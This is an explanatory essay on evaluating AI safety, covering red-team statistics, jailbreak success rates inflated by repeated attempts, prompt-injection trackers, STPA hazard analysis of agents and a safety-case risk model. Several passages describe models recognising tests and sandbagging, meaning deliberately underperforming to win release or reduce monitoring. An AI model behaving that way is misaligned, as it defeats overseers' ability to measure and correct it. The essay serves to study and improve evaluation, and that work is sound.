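A larger sample gives a tighter upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the sample, but no limit for other prompts. If the assistant makes mistakes only when a customer returns half of an order, and none of the 520 test requests involves such a return, another 5,000 requests of the same kind won't reveal those mistakes.

Kaur measured one aspect of this problem by comparing AdvBench and another popular set, HarmBench, to 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The lower score is weaker evidence against the test sets than it may seem, because most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, and a good collection of attacks should differ from ordinary use. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large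 public collection of them.

Public test sets can also become less reliable as they age. Once the prompts are online, they may end up in the training data of later models. A model can then do well by recognising the prompts, so a clean result is weak evidence of how it would handle a request in new words.

The list of harms can also be too narrow. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that a standard benchmark measures only how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that the developers chose in advance. Gaikwad is responding to studies in which automated red teaming found more vulnerabilities than people did on such benchmarks, at lower cost, which led some readers to conclude that human testers were becoming dispensable. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts to one current model produced harms that English benchmarks had missed, and proposes bringing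 in evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

Evaluators are cautious about generalizing from their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Single prompts and refusals

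Many test sets send one request and score one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises this practice and the use of refusal rates as a measure of safety. The post gives recommendations based on the company's experience of testing, rather than results from a single experiment. It says that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

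In one example described by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user wants to target vulnerable people. A test that scored each reply separately could give the model full marks.

Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives any inappropriate reply. Each conversation therefore counts as one trial, for the same reason that an adaptive campaign does.

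Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested 15 models with both single requests and longer conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single requests and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. Cisco also found that the two methods ranked the models differently, so a buyer who looked only at single requests might choose the wrong model. Cisco sells AI security products, which gives it a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and some increase is expected when an attacker gets several chances. These factors explain the higher success rates more easily than the change in ranking.

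Refusal rates are also flawed because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A model that refused every question about suicide would pass a refusal test but fail to direct anyone to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and it asks for the same in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers applying for grants.

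At least one public ranking now takes this approach. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. A model that refuses everything can't come first, but applying the rule of three still requires the number of harmful requests and the number of failures.

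### When success rates can be compared

Researchers calculate attack success rates in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival method on the same model. The rival method got one reply to each harmful request, while the researchers' method got 392 and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful. With 392 chances, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%). Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by how many patients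 survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three.

They then tried an older model, Llama 2, on 160 supposedly harmful requests without any special attack, and collected 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent effectiveness of some jailbreaks comes from trying many times.

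A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a new tracker from the security company Gray Swan that gives this number for attacks that hide instructions in material the AI is processing. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models. If the attempts were independent, attacks that each had only a one-in-six chance of success would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 94% of the time.

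A reported failure rate also depends on what the developer counts. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the share of those responses that were harmful. That rate matters most to users, because they receive individual responses. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials.

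Even when attacks are counted the same way, errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose that two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests, and that the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. On the first system, the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. This example follows one by Chouldechova and colleagues, who also cite a real case in which judges often mistook an older Claude model's safe replies for harmful ones. They want researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each system.

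Some prompts in a red-team set may not be harmful. One set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it counted as a failure. Of ten prompts about political activities in the same set, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Such prompts make a model look less safe than it is. Prompts that even an unsafe model would refuse make a clean result look stronger than it is, because they increase the sample size without adding any evidence.

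### Whether the testers drew out the full capability

A clean result may also reflect a weak attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that the testers' instructions, the make-up of the team, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model can change the results significantly. They also cite research that questions whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results at all.

If evaluators don't find out how to get a model to perform at its best, they may mistake their own lack of skill for a limit of the model. Guidance for outside evaluators from the international network NAAIMES (2026) therefore includes separate experiments to find this out, a process called capability elicitation.

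The form of the test can have the same effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that can run code and use other software may fail to answer a difficult question in one message but work out the answer over several hours. An evaluator who allowed only one message would record a clean result.

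Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a system and then several interacting agents. Evaluators therefore need more trials, and each trial of these larger setups takes longer.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between the two, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

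Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains the company's concern that a model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A person might have instructed the model to do this, or it might do so on its own to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring of it.

Extra tests can't solve this problem, because a single fact about the model may determine all the results. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 20% chance of producing a clean result, whether there are 520 prompts or 520,000. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, so a clean result can't cut the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of five. Kaur makes a more general version of this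 argument and adds that a positive control may also mislead. If the reference model doesn't hide its behaviour but the target does, the testers will look more capable than they are.

In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist discussed the system card for Claude 4, the document in which Anthropic reported its safety tests. If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things? If so, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tests are no evidence about whether the model is deceptive, however carefully Anthropic ran them. nostalgebraist did doubt that the model was deceptive, but mostly for reasons not in the card.

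Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on records of real work inside the company. This should make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, but it is hard to know by how much, because a model that recognised a test and gave no sign of it would leave the same record as one that noticed nothing. Anthropic also intends to keep parallel lines of argument, so that its conclusions don't rest on behaviour in tests alone.

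## How does structured hazard analysis find dangers without an attacker?

Hazard analysts work from a description of a system, so their findings don't depend on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They need a procedure that makes them consider possibilities they would otherwise skip, and engineers had several long before chatbots existed.

### Three older techniques

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. Many teams score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first. In an FMEA of the refund assistant, one entry would cover the link to the warehouse's list of returns. If the link went down, the assistant might refuse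 every refund or pay without checking. FMEA covers parts thoroughly, but analysts usually consider one failure at a time.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a refund paid twice, and branches down into its causes. At an "or" branch any single cause is enough, while an "and" branch requires all of them. If the causes at an "and" branch are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a refund is paid twice only when the warehouse record is out of date, which happens in one claim in 100, and the duplicate check fails, which happens one time in 50. The probability of a double payment is then one in 5,000. That estimate would be too low if one database fault could cause both problems.

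Hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP, come from the process industries, such as chemicals. A team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could block the pipe and what would then overheat. Teams can also apply guide words to information. In the shop, combining "late" with "warehouse update" would lead the team directly to the double payment.

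### Why methods built for hardware fit AI badly

Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed techniques such as FMEA without noticing that these techniques assume parts fail at random and at measured rates. A manufacturer can run a thousand relays until they break and report the average time between failures, but software doesn't wear out. If two programs corrupt a record by writing to it at the same moment, they will do so again whenever that timing recurs, until somebody changes the design. Engineers call such failures systematic, and failure rates for individual parts do little to reveal them.

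Machine learning makes this harder because developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from its design. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA focuses on defects in single components and so misses harm caused by interactions between components that have no defects.

Thomas (2017) gives an example from aviation in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*. Software on the Airbus A320 kept the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, locked until it detected a landing. Its conditions for detecting one included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. After one unusual landing, the software kept the reversers locked until nine seconds after touchdown and prevented the pilots from overriding it. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire. No part was broken, and the software did what its designers had specified.

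Khlaaf's argument is strongest against the use of failure rates, because nobody has a credible average time between failures for a language model's judgement. It is weaker against the questions engineers ask when they use the older techniques. An engineer can usefully ask what happens if a content filter stops working without knowing how often it will, and engineers never needed failure rates to use HAZOP's guide words. Khlaaf herself describes FMEA as one tool within a broader assessment, and names STPA among the methods that engineers need for harm arising from interactions.

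### The four steps of STPA

STPA treats an accident as a loss of control. According to *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), a controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe the system's state. One example in the article is a Google program called the rightsizer, which cuts an internal service's quota of computing capacity if the service consistently uses less than its share.

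The analysts begin by naming losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an outage, and the hazard is a service with less capacity than it needs.

They then draw a "control structure", a diagram that shows which parts of the system command which others and what feedback each receives. The rightsizer commands the quota system, which reports how much capacity each service is using. In other analyses, the boxes may represent managers, regulators or AI agents.

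For every command on the diagram, the analysts ask whether it could cause a hazard in four situations:

- nobody gives the command when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is wrong or inadequate;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Some commands are unsafe when given, such as cutting a quota below what a service needs. The analysts turn this example into a requirement that the rightsizer never make such a cut.

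In the last step of STPA, analysts look for the causes in four places. The rightsizer might decide wrongly, or it might decide correctly based on wrong feedback. Its command might never reach the quota system, or the quota system might receive it and do something else.

The weak point in Google's system was the feedback. Its engineers had worked hard on how to calculate new quotas but understood less well how current use was measured, which was complicated. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a quota to match. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was notified. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

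The system was in a hazardous state for those weeks but had not yet suffered a loss, so there was time to act if anybody had known to look. Falzone and Treynor Sloss use the outage to explain STPA and don't claim the method predicted it.

### A calendar agent that gives away a secret

An AI agent is a model that can use other software to carry out a task. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change them and send email.

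An agent can cause harm even when there is no attacker and every tool works. For example, a user adds an appointment for tomorrow at noon to treat a sexually transmitted disease, but already has a one-hour work meeting with Bob at that time. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent resolves the clash but reveals the appointment to colleagues in its email about the change.

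Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, including those who never use the agent. They ask what each person values and turn each value into a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, and the other attendees value timely news, so hearing late about a change is also a loss. They then ask which of the agent's actions could lead to each loss, and which losses are important enough to address.

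They do not draw a control structure or apply STPA's four questions to each command, but both steps are easy to add as an illustration. The user commands the agent, which commands the calendar and the email service. The calendar returns the full details of every event. The user receives a question about moving a meeting but does not see the email before it is sent, which is a gap in the feedback. The table continues the illustration by applying the four questions to two of the agent's commands.

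| When could the command be unsafe? | Change an event | Send an email |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Two events stay at the same hour and the user misses one | An attendee turns up at the old time |
| The agent gives it | The agent moves a meeting that could not be moved | The email reveals a private appointment |
| It is mistimed | The agent moves the meeting before the user agrees | The email announces a new time that the calendar then rejects |
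| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Not applicable to a single change | The agent stops after telling three of five attendees |

An analyst would look for causes of the leak in the same four places as at Google. The agent might explain the change because polite emails usually give a reason. The calendar's feedback might not mark any event as private. The email might go to a group address with more members than the user remembers. The calendar service might also send its own notice with the title included. Only the first of these causes lies in the AI model, so a better-behaved model would not remove the others.

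### From a requirement to an enforceable rule

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the losses they identify. Notification emails must contain only essential event details, and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

A language model may usually follow such sentences, but nobody can verify that it always will. The researchers therefore rewrite them as rules that ordinary software can check. Under the privacy rule, all details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Each email must leave out whatever is private from its recipient. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so the agent may not tell him about it, and no software has to recognise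 that the appointment's title is medical.

The notification rule is about order. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

Developers can then sort the agent's actions into four groups. Some are forbidden, such as passing private data into an email, and others are compulsory, such as the notifications. The agent may take some safe actions without asking, while doubtful ones need the user's confirmation. Doshi and colleagues want few confirmations because people who see too many requests get used to approving them. They also doubt that a second AI model could guard the first one reliably. It might fail to identify a sensitive appointment from its title, or block harmless emails.

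The rules do not match the requirements exactly. The requirement to "promptly notify" has become the rule "send an email next", which an email that never arrives would satisfy. Read strictly, the privacy rule may also forbid too much. The agent chose three o'clock because noon was taken, so the new time is partly derived from the private appointment. A confirmation from the user could let the agent share the new time, but the agent would have to ask the user another question.

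### What the formal check covered

To test the approach, the researchers described the agent, its tools and its messages in Alloy, a language based on formal logic. Alloy's analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length and looks for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With them, it found none. The agent remained useful under the rules, since it could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

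In one respect this is stronger evidence than a red-team campaign that finds no violations, because the analyser examines every sequence up to its length limit, whereas testers try a sample. But the analyser examines a description of the system, so the result applies to a real agent only if the tools behave as described, the privacy labels are correct and no tool call can bypass the check. Violations that need a longer sequence could also remain.

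The software to intercept the agent's calls and a supply of reliable labels are both future work. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that offers only optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels stating what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company could trust such labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

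The check also covers only the hazards that the analysts chose to address. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but neither of their requirements would prevent this, so an agent that meets both could still lose its user an important client.

### Does the analysis pay?

Judging by what they publish, AI companies have been slow to adopt such methods. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. A good workshop may find many hazards, but it is hard for a reviewer to tell afterwards which interactions the experts considered.

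The best-known evidence on how much work the analysis takes comes from a pilot at Google that Mylius cites. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, and Google concluded that their analysis, if done at the outset, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If both worked half-time, that is five months of one person's labour, which would be little work for such a result. However, Google made this judgement in hindsight. One of the two people who wrote Google's account also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the pilot was about the reliability of online services rather than harm from AI.

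Google has since extended the method to some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took weeks of engineers' time and that together the analyses revealed hundreds of scenarios, many of which the company could fix before an outage. They do not say how many would have caused an outage, or how many an ordinary design review would have caught. By March 2026 Google engineers were teaching the method to others. Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026) claim in their announcement, *STPA for Software Workshop*, that most of the outages nobody is looking for come from interactions in which everything works to specification.

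A smaller analysis can also be useful. The slides for *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describe an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours of work in total. They judged the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

There is much less evidence that STPA beats less structured methods on AI systems. The method's creators say that it takes less time than traditional techniques and finds more causes of accidents, and Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues repeat this claim in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but he did not give the same AI system to two teams and compare their lists. He recommends that companies run a similar test, in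 which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the hazards already on file and record the hours spent. Until somebody publishes such a trial, the case for STPA in AI rests mainly on its record in other fields and on the plausibility of its questions.

### What the method cannot do

STPA lists ways in which harm could happen but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands could yield 80 unsafe commands, at four per command, and 320 causal scenarios, at four per unsafe command. A team that can fix 30 of them this year needs some way to choose. Mylius replies that analysts can start with the worst losses and follow only the commands that could lead to them, and that there is little data for estimating the probability of severe and unprecedented harms anyway. This reply is fair for catastrophes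 but helps less with the refund assistant, where the shop has thousands of past transactions it should use. Estimating how much harm to expect requires methods other than STPA.

The analysis can also miss dangers if the diagram is incomplete or wrong. If the analyst of the calendar agent did not know that the calendar service sends its own notices, no question about the agent's emails would reveal the leak. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that people found it very difficult to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and that choosing the right level of detail was a major obstacle. The exercise was still worthwhile, because teams new to STPA often discovered missing feedback simply by drawing their system. A diagram also lets colleagues see and correct an engineer's mistaken understanding of the system.

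Nobody can prove that a structured hazard analysis is complete. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that a command can be unsafe in only four ways, so a reviewer can check that the analysts considered all four for every arrow on the diagram. A workshop's notes seldom allow such a check. But the check covers only the arrows on the diagram and can't reveal one that was left out. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that nobody can verify before release whether an analysis has found every route to harm. Some routes become known only through accidents, often years later, and companies tend to keep their accident records private. Siddique also expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees for the same system. If so, a second independent analysis is worth paying for where the stakes are high.

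Structured hazard analysis is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because they think it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. Robots that take spoken instructions raise a similar problem. *ARGOS* (2026) criticises automated hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", because a robot's behaviour depends on whatever its user asks for next. It proposes deriving hazards from combinations of attributes instead.

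Mylius proposes analysing the system around the model. A chatbot may have countless uses, but the company that runs it has a limited number of filters, identity checks, moderators and emergency procedures. An analyst can ask, for example, what happens if the company suspends a dangerous account too late or restores it too soon. This approach makes the work manageable and probably covers many organisational failures that red teams seldom see. It does not identify every kind of harmful advice the chatbot could give, so developers still need people to explore what the model does, as well as their existing threat models for the most serious misuse.

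As with the shop's rule about second claims, somebody still has to test whether the system obeys each requirement.

### When an AI writes the analysis

Filling in 320 scenarios is tedious, so engineers increasingly ask language models to do it. Mylius sees this as an advantage of structured methods, because they divide the work into small tasks that a person can check. In the method used by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure, a model proposes unsafe commands and their causes, and the engineers reject bad proposals and add their own. The researchers hope this will also counter confirmation bias, the tendency of designers to overlook faults in their own work.

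The drafts are useful but unreliable. According to studies that Siddique cites, 64% of one model's hazard-analysis responses contained something useful, and experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed in an STPA. In a test of four models on HAZOP, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid. Most of these studies used models that are now old, but *SAFARI* (2026) found a related weakness when it compared nine leading models with safety records from the car industry. The models wrote plausible hazards but classified the risk unreliably, leaving out details of the driving situation and misjudging how easily a driver could regain control. The test covered only one kind of malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force.

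AI tools that perform hazard analysis can create hazards of their own. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to the whole class of these tools. They found that such a tool could cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, leave no record of which model produced which entry, or email a report that still contained known errors.

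Tetteh and colleagues' own tool prevents the AI model from skipping questions. Ordinary software creates an entry for each of the four questions about every command, and the model must either describe an unsafe command or explain why the question doesn't apply. Even so, the number of unsafe commands varied widely between models. With the same instructions and three test systems (a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), the five models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. The researchers had no list from human experts for comparison, so they could not tell whether the short lists missed dangers or the long ones were padded. One model also returned eight incomplete answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The tool logged these substitutions, but a hurried reader could mistake the entries for the model's considered judgements.

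The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a citation, and scored each of the tool's responses from 0 to 2. Giving the tool 21 specific rules for hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The scores measure how the tool writes, and the researchers set the marking scheme themselves.

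Siddique worries more about the engineers who read the drafts. An AI's list may shape how they think about hazards, and checking it leaves less time to look for what it left out. They may also doubt a hazard that the AI didn't mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. In Siddique's theory, these effects multiply. For example, using invented figures, if each effect left an engineer with 80% of their previous ability to find hazards, all four together would leave about 41%.

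Suppose that an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards, an AI would find 50%, and the two sets of findings are independent. If they work separately and combine their lists, they should find 85%. If the engineer starts from the AI's draft and suffers all four effects, the engineer's own share falls to about 29% and the combined list covers only 64%, less than the engineer would find alone.

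Siddique has not measured these effects in hazard analysis. The estimate that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking an AI's draft is also a guess informed by research on automation. The closest evidence is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Even if the true effects are smaller, engineers can easily take the precaution of writing their own list of hazards first and then asking the AI what they have missed, although Siddique warns that they may still be too quick to drop a hazard the AI does not confirm.

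## How can red-team results be turned into an estimate of risk?

Suppose a red team reports that it broke a chatbot's safeguards in 40 hours. That much work would deter someone who wants a free pair of shoes, but not someone prepared to spend a year on a biological weapon. The figure also leaves out what the attacker would gain. If attackers could get the same help from a good library in 30 hours, they would have little reason to use the chatbot, and the failure would add almost nothing to the danger. FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaks have the same limitation.

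The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends a five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include results from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and the institute wants outsiders to gather it or at least check it.

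The five steps do not specify how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces one possible method, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They use the example of a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm.

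### From a red-team campaign to a delay

The threat model in the example is a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience, and has less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask to cause the harm. If they leave out an easy route to the same harm, the resulting estimate will understate the risk. When there are too many routes to cover, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, because someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

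Each member of the red team then tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected assistant's. The developer plots the number of requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. This curve is more informative than a single figure, such as 40 hours for the first request, because it also shows how long later requests take. After 40 hours on the first request, a tester might need only a few minutes for each one after that, using a method of evading the safeguards that works for every request. If each request instead took 40 hours, 50 requests would take 2,000 hours.

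Account bans need separate treatment, because a tester who keeps getting banned spends less time looking for weaknesses. In the main campaign, the developer therefore doesn't ban testers, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. If a new account takes ten hours to obtain and a tester would have lost twelve of them, a score of 40 hours becomes 160. The testers can't try illegal ways of getting an account, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save a criminal.

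Clymer and colleagues make a similar correction for filter updates. The developer in their example updates its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. A tester who found a weakness could rush through the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas a real novice has other work to do and could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the filters after every three fulfilled requests during the test.

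Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends the trend to estimate how long the safeguards would delay a novice who needs a given number of answers.

### Three situations to compare

To turn the delay into a risk, Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm per year in three situations: without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with the assistant and its safeguards. The calculation has the same form each time:

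risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. Only p(t) changes from one situation to another. Experts estimate it for a world without the assistant, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate it for the unprotected version. (The published equation for the situation without the assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

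The calculation uses the red team's results only when it accounts for safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, which takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for 60 requests takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as an unhindered novice has on day 30. The safeguards therefore shift the curve of success probability over time to the right. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with safeguards minus the risk without the assistant.

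The figures in this example are invented. Novices make 100 attempts a year at some kind of large-scale harm. Most give up after a month, but ten keep going for a year. The safeguards delay everyone by two months.

| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
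| Three months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Twelve months | 10 | 1% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The bottom row is the sum of each row's attempts multiplied by its chance of success. Without the assistant, that is 30 × 0.1% plus 10 × 1%, or 0.13 successes a year, which is about one every eight years. An unprotected assistant would raise the rate to one every 16 months.

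The last column follows from the delay. People who give up after a month never get past the safeguards. A three-month attempt has one useful month left, so its chance of success is 0.1%, the same as for a one-month attempt with an unprotected assistant. A twelve-month attempt has ten useful months left, and the example assumes a 3.5% chance of success. The total is 0.38 successes a year, or about one every two years and eight months. The assistant adds 0.25 successes a year with safeguards and 0.63 without them, so the safeguards remove about 60% of the added risk.

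### When the safeguards become cheaper to evade

Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.3 added successes a year. The assistant adds 0.25, so the developer can release it. Then somebody publishes a method that reduces the delay from two months to one. A three-month attempt now has two useful months, and a twelve-month attempt has eleven. If the curve is roughly straight between the known points, their chances of success are about 0.55% and 3.75%. Expected successes rise to 0.54 a year and the assistant's contribution rises to 0.41, which is over the limit.

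The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected successes with safeguards | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| The delay falls to one month | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| The delay falls to nothing | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Twenty attempts last a year and 50 last a month | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| There are ten times as many attempts of every length | 3.8 | 2.5 |

In this example, the most important input is the number of people who would persist for a year. With the safeguards in place, everyone else is no better off than without the assistant, so the ten long attempts account for the whole 0.25. Even if the red team was wrong about the delay and it was zero, the added risk would be two and a half times the estimate. If the experts were wrong about the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the added risk would be wrong by the same factor. An error in the damage per success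 would matter just as much, and more red teaming would not correct either mistake.

A nine-month delay would remove the added risk entirely. A year-long attempt would then have three useful months and a 1% chance of success, the same chance as without the assistant. A longer delay wouldn't reduce the risk further, because attackers can always ignore the assistant. The published equations don't include this lower limit on risk, so an analyst who applied them mechanically could wrongly conclude that very strong safeguards make the world safer than if nobody had built the assistant.

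Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden collapse, in which a method appears that defeats all the safeguards and the developer can't repair them. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because novices need time to use the model's answers. A developer that keeps testing after release and can restrict access within a month would act in time. The three-month figure depends on the chosen inputs, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

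### What the estimate takes for granted

The calculation treats the red team's time as a lower limit on a novice's time. For this to hold, Clymer and colleagues require testers who are on average more competent than the novices, at least as well resourced, and strongly motivated. The developer in their paper hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than others. The testers own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release.

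These are sensible precautions, but the requirement compares averages. An exceptional attacker among millions of users could find a method that no tester found, and novices could then copy it. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers search the internet for published methods and buy them on black markets.

The model must also behave in the test as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in May 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument has weakened as models have become better at telling tests from real use. They also argued that a model with bad goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause mass harm, and this argument does not depend on the model's abilities.

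The risk calculation rests on six further assumptions:

- a success takes at least two weeks;
- the number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly;
- each attempt is independent of the others;
- the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes;
- novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant;
- they make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain nothing from more.

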